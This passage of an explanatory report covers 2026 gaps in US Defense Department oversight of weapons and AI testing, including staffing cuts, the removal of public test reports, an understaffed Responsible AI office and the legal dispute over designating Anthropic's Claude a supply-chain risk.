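Another gap is in the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that lets the armed forces develop and field weapons without some of the usual steps. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such projects. Its staff feared that the forces could use the route to avoid operational tests. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether explicit requirements are needed to bring these projects under the office's oversight.

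The reduced capacity is well documented, but no specific failure has been traced to it. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk, not a confirmed case of troops receiving a system with an undetected problem. GAO's figures also cover weapons of every kind, so they don't show how much oversight AI systems have lost. Proving that the cuts caused a failure would require finding a fault in a weapon already in use and showing that the office would probably have caught it with its former staff. The lack of such a case is only weakly reassuring, because an office with fewer people is likely to discover fewer faults. A fault can also stay hidden for years if the system is never used in the conditions that expose it.

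### The removal of public test reports

Looking for such a case has also become harder for outsiders. On 30 July 2026, the testing office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group. The decision became public in August. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the office's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a military access card to reach the collection.

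The department's reason is that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles", a phrase quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*. The concern is reasonable, because a language model can read thousands of pages and connect a radar's weakness in one report with the ship that carries it in another. But for the old reports, the change mainly inconveniences people who don't know where else to look. Foreign governments have had up to 25 years to copy those reports. The files were still on the department's site on 17 August for anyone who had the addresses, and POGO has published links to them.

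Withholding future reports would protect more information but also prevent more scrutiny. A defence official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the public could read them. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report that needs no distribution controls, and POGO cites another law that requires the department to publish its mandatory reports to Congress. POGO concludes that the removal appears to violate federal law, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

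If Congress still receives every report, its members can question the department about a weapon's failings. But researchers outside government could no longer compare test results from before and after the staff cuts, which is one of the few ways to tell whether the cuts had any effect. A civilian agency that wanted to borrow a military system would also have more trouble learning where it had failed.

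### The office for Responsible AI

The department calls its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." CDAO leads the effort, while the armed forces and defense agencies do much of the work. In October 2026, GAO reported that the department had counted 378 AI use cases as of February. GenAI.mil could be a single entry in an inventory like this, so it isn't clear how the inventory could reflect what two million people do with the chatbot.

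Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that CDAO had authority for ten posts in Responsible AI but had filled only three by February 2026. These staff are supposed to supply the guidance and tools that let others test the 378 uses, which three people could not test themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes GAO's report at length, adds that CDAO is unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganises. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete.

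The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, but that toolkit came out in December 2024, so it doesn't obviously explain the later months. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems they could have worked on together. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices while setting up its own oversight. These meetings matter for expanded use because one service may already know where a system fails before another adopts it.

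GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use case each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. However, EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of the requirements for their system matched the department's principles for Responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output.

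These ten cases weren't a random sample, so they don't show that about 40% of all 378 lack such requirements. Two services described specific obstacles in their comments. The Marine Corps said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, where some of the most consequential uses are likely to be. The Air Force said suppliers revealed too little about their models' data and workings, which makes it hard to judge how different a new setting is from the one a model was built for.

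GAO recommended that CDAO give the council a charter, with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. DoD agreed with both recommendations, but one from an earlier report, with which it had partially agreed, was still open in September 2025. In that report, GAO asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. DoD submitted a plan in August 2024 but had provided no further information by September 2025.

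### The dispute with Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic contractually limited how the department could use its model Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion, explains that the company had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February 2026 Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term within three days. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk.

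The two sides disagreed less about immediate plans than about who should set the limits. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that it nevertheless rejected any restrictions, citing national security. Elected governments have a good claim to decide how their armed forces fight, and a commander can't easily stop mid-operation to check a supplier's terms. Anthropic could reply that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe or wrong, and that a customer with no plans for that purpose gives up little by agreeing not to use it that way.

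In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, one of the excluded uses. Testing could support or undermine that claim, but the statement itself was not a test result. His objection to domestic mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties, so better test results would not have addressed it.

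Reliability was not the main issue in court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) describes arguments that the ruling gave the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, and that Hegseth had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) explains that Hegseth made two designations under different laws. The courts have treated them differently.

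| Law | Court | Rulings in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal district court in California | Suspended the designation in March and ruled against the government in August |
| Section 4713 of Title 41 | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Refused to pause the designation in April and upheld it in September |

In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the California court called the government's record of its reasons "slim". According to the order, the government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The designation itself was narrower. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* notes that the government told the court it would not prevent contractors from using Claude on work for other customers.

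The appeals court gave more weight to the department's judgement. When it declined to pause the other designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, according to MeriTalk. In September it ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. None of these rulings settles whether Claude would work well enough in an autonomous weapon, because the judges did not have to decide that.

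Replacing Claude requires new testing. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The department had used Claude for military purposes since 2024, according to NTD. A unit that had built an assistant on Claude and tested it on its own intelligence reports would have to repeat the test with another company's model by early September. If the replacement missed more of the important details, the unit might have to use a weaker assistant or go without one after the deadline.
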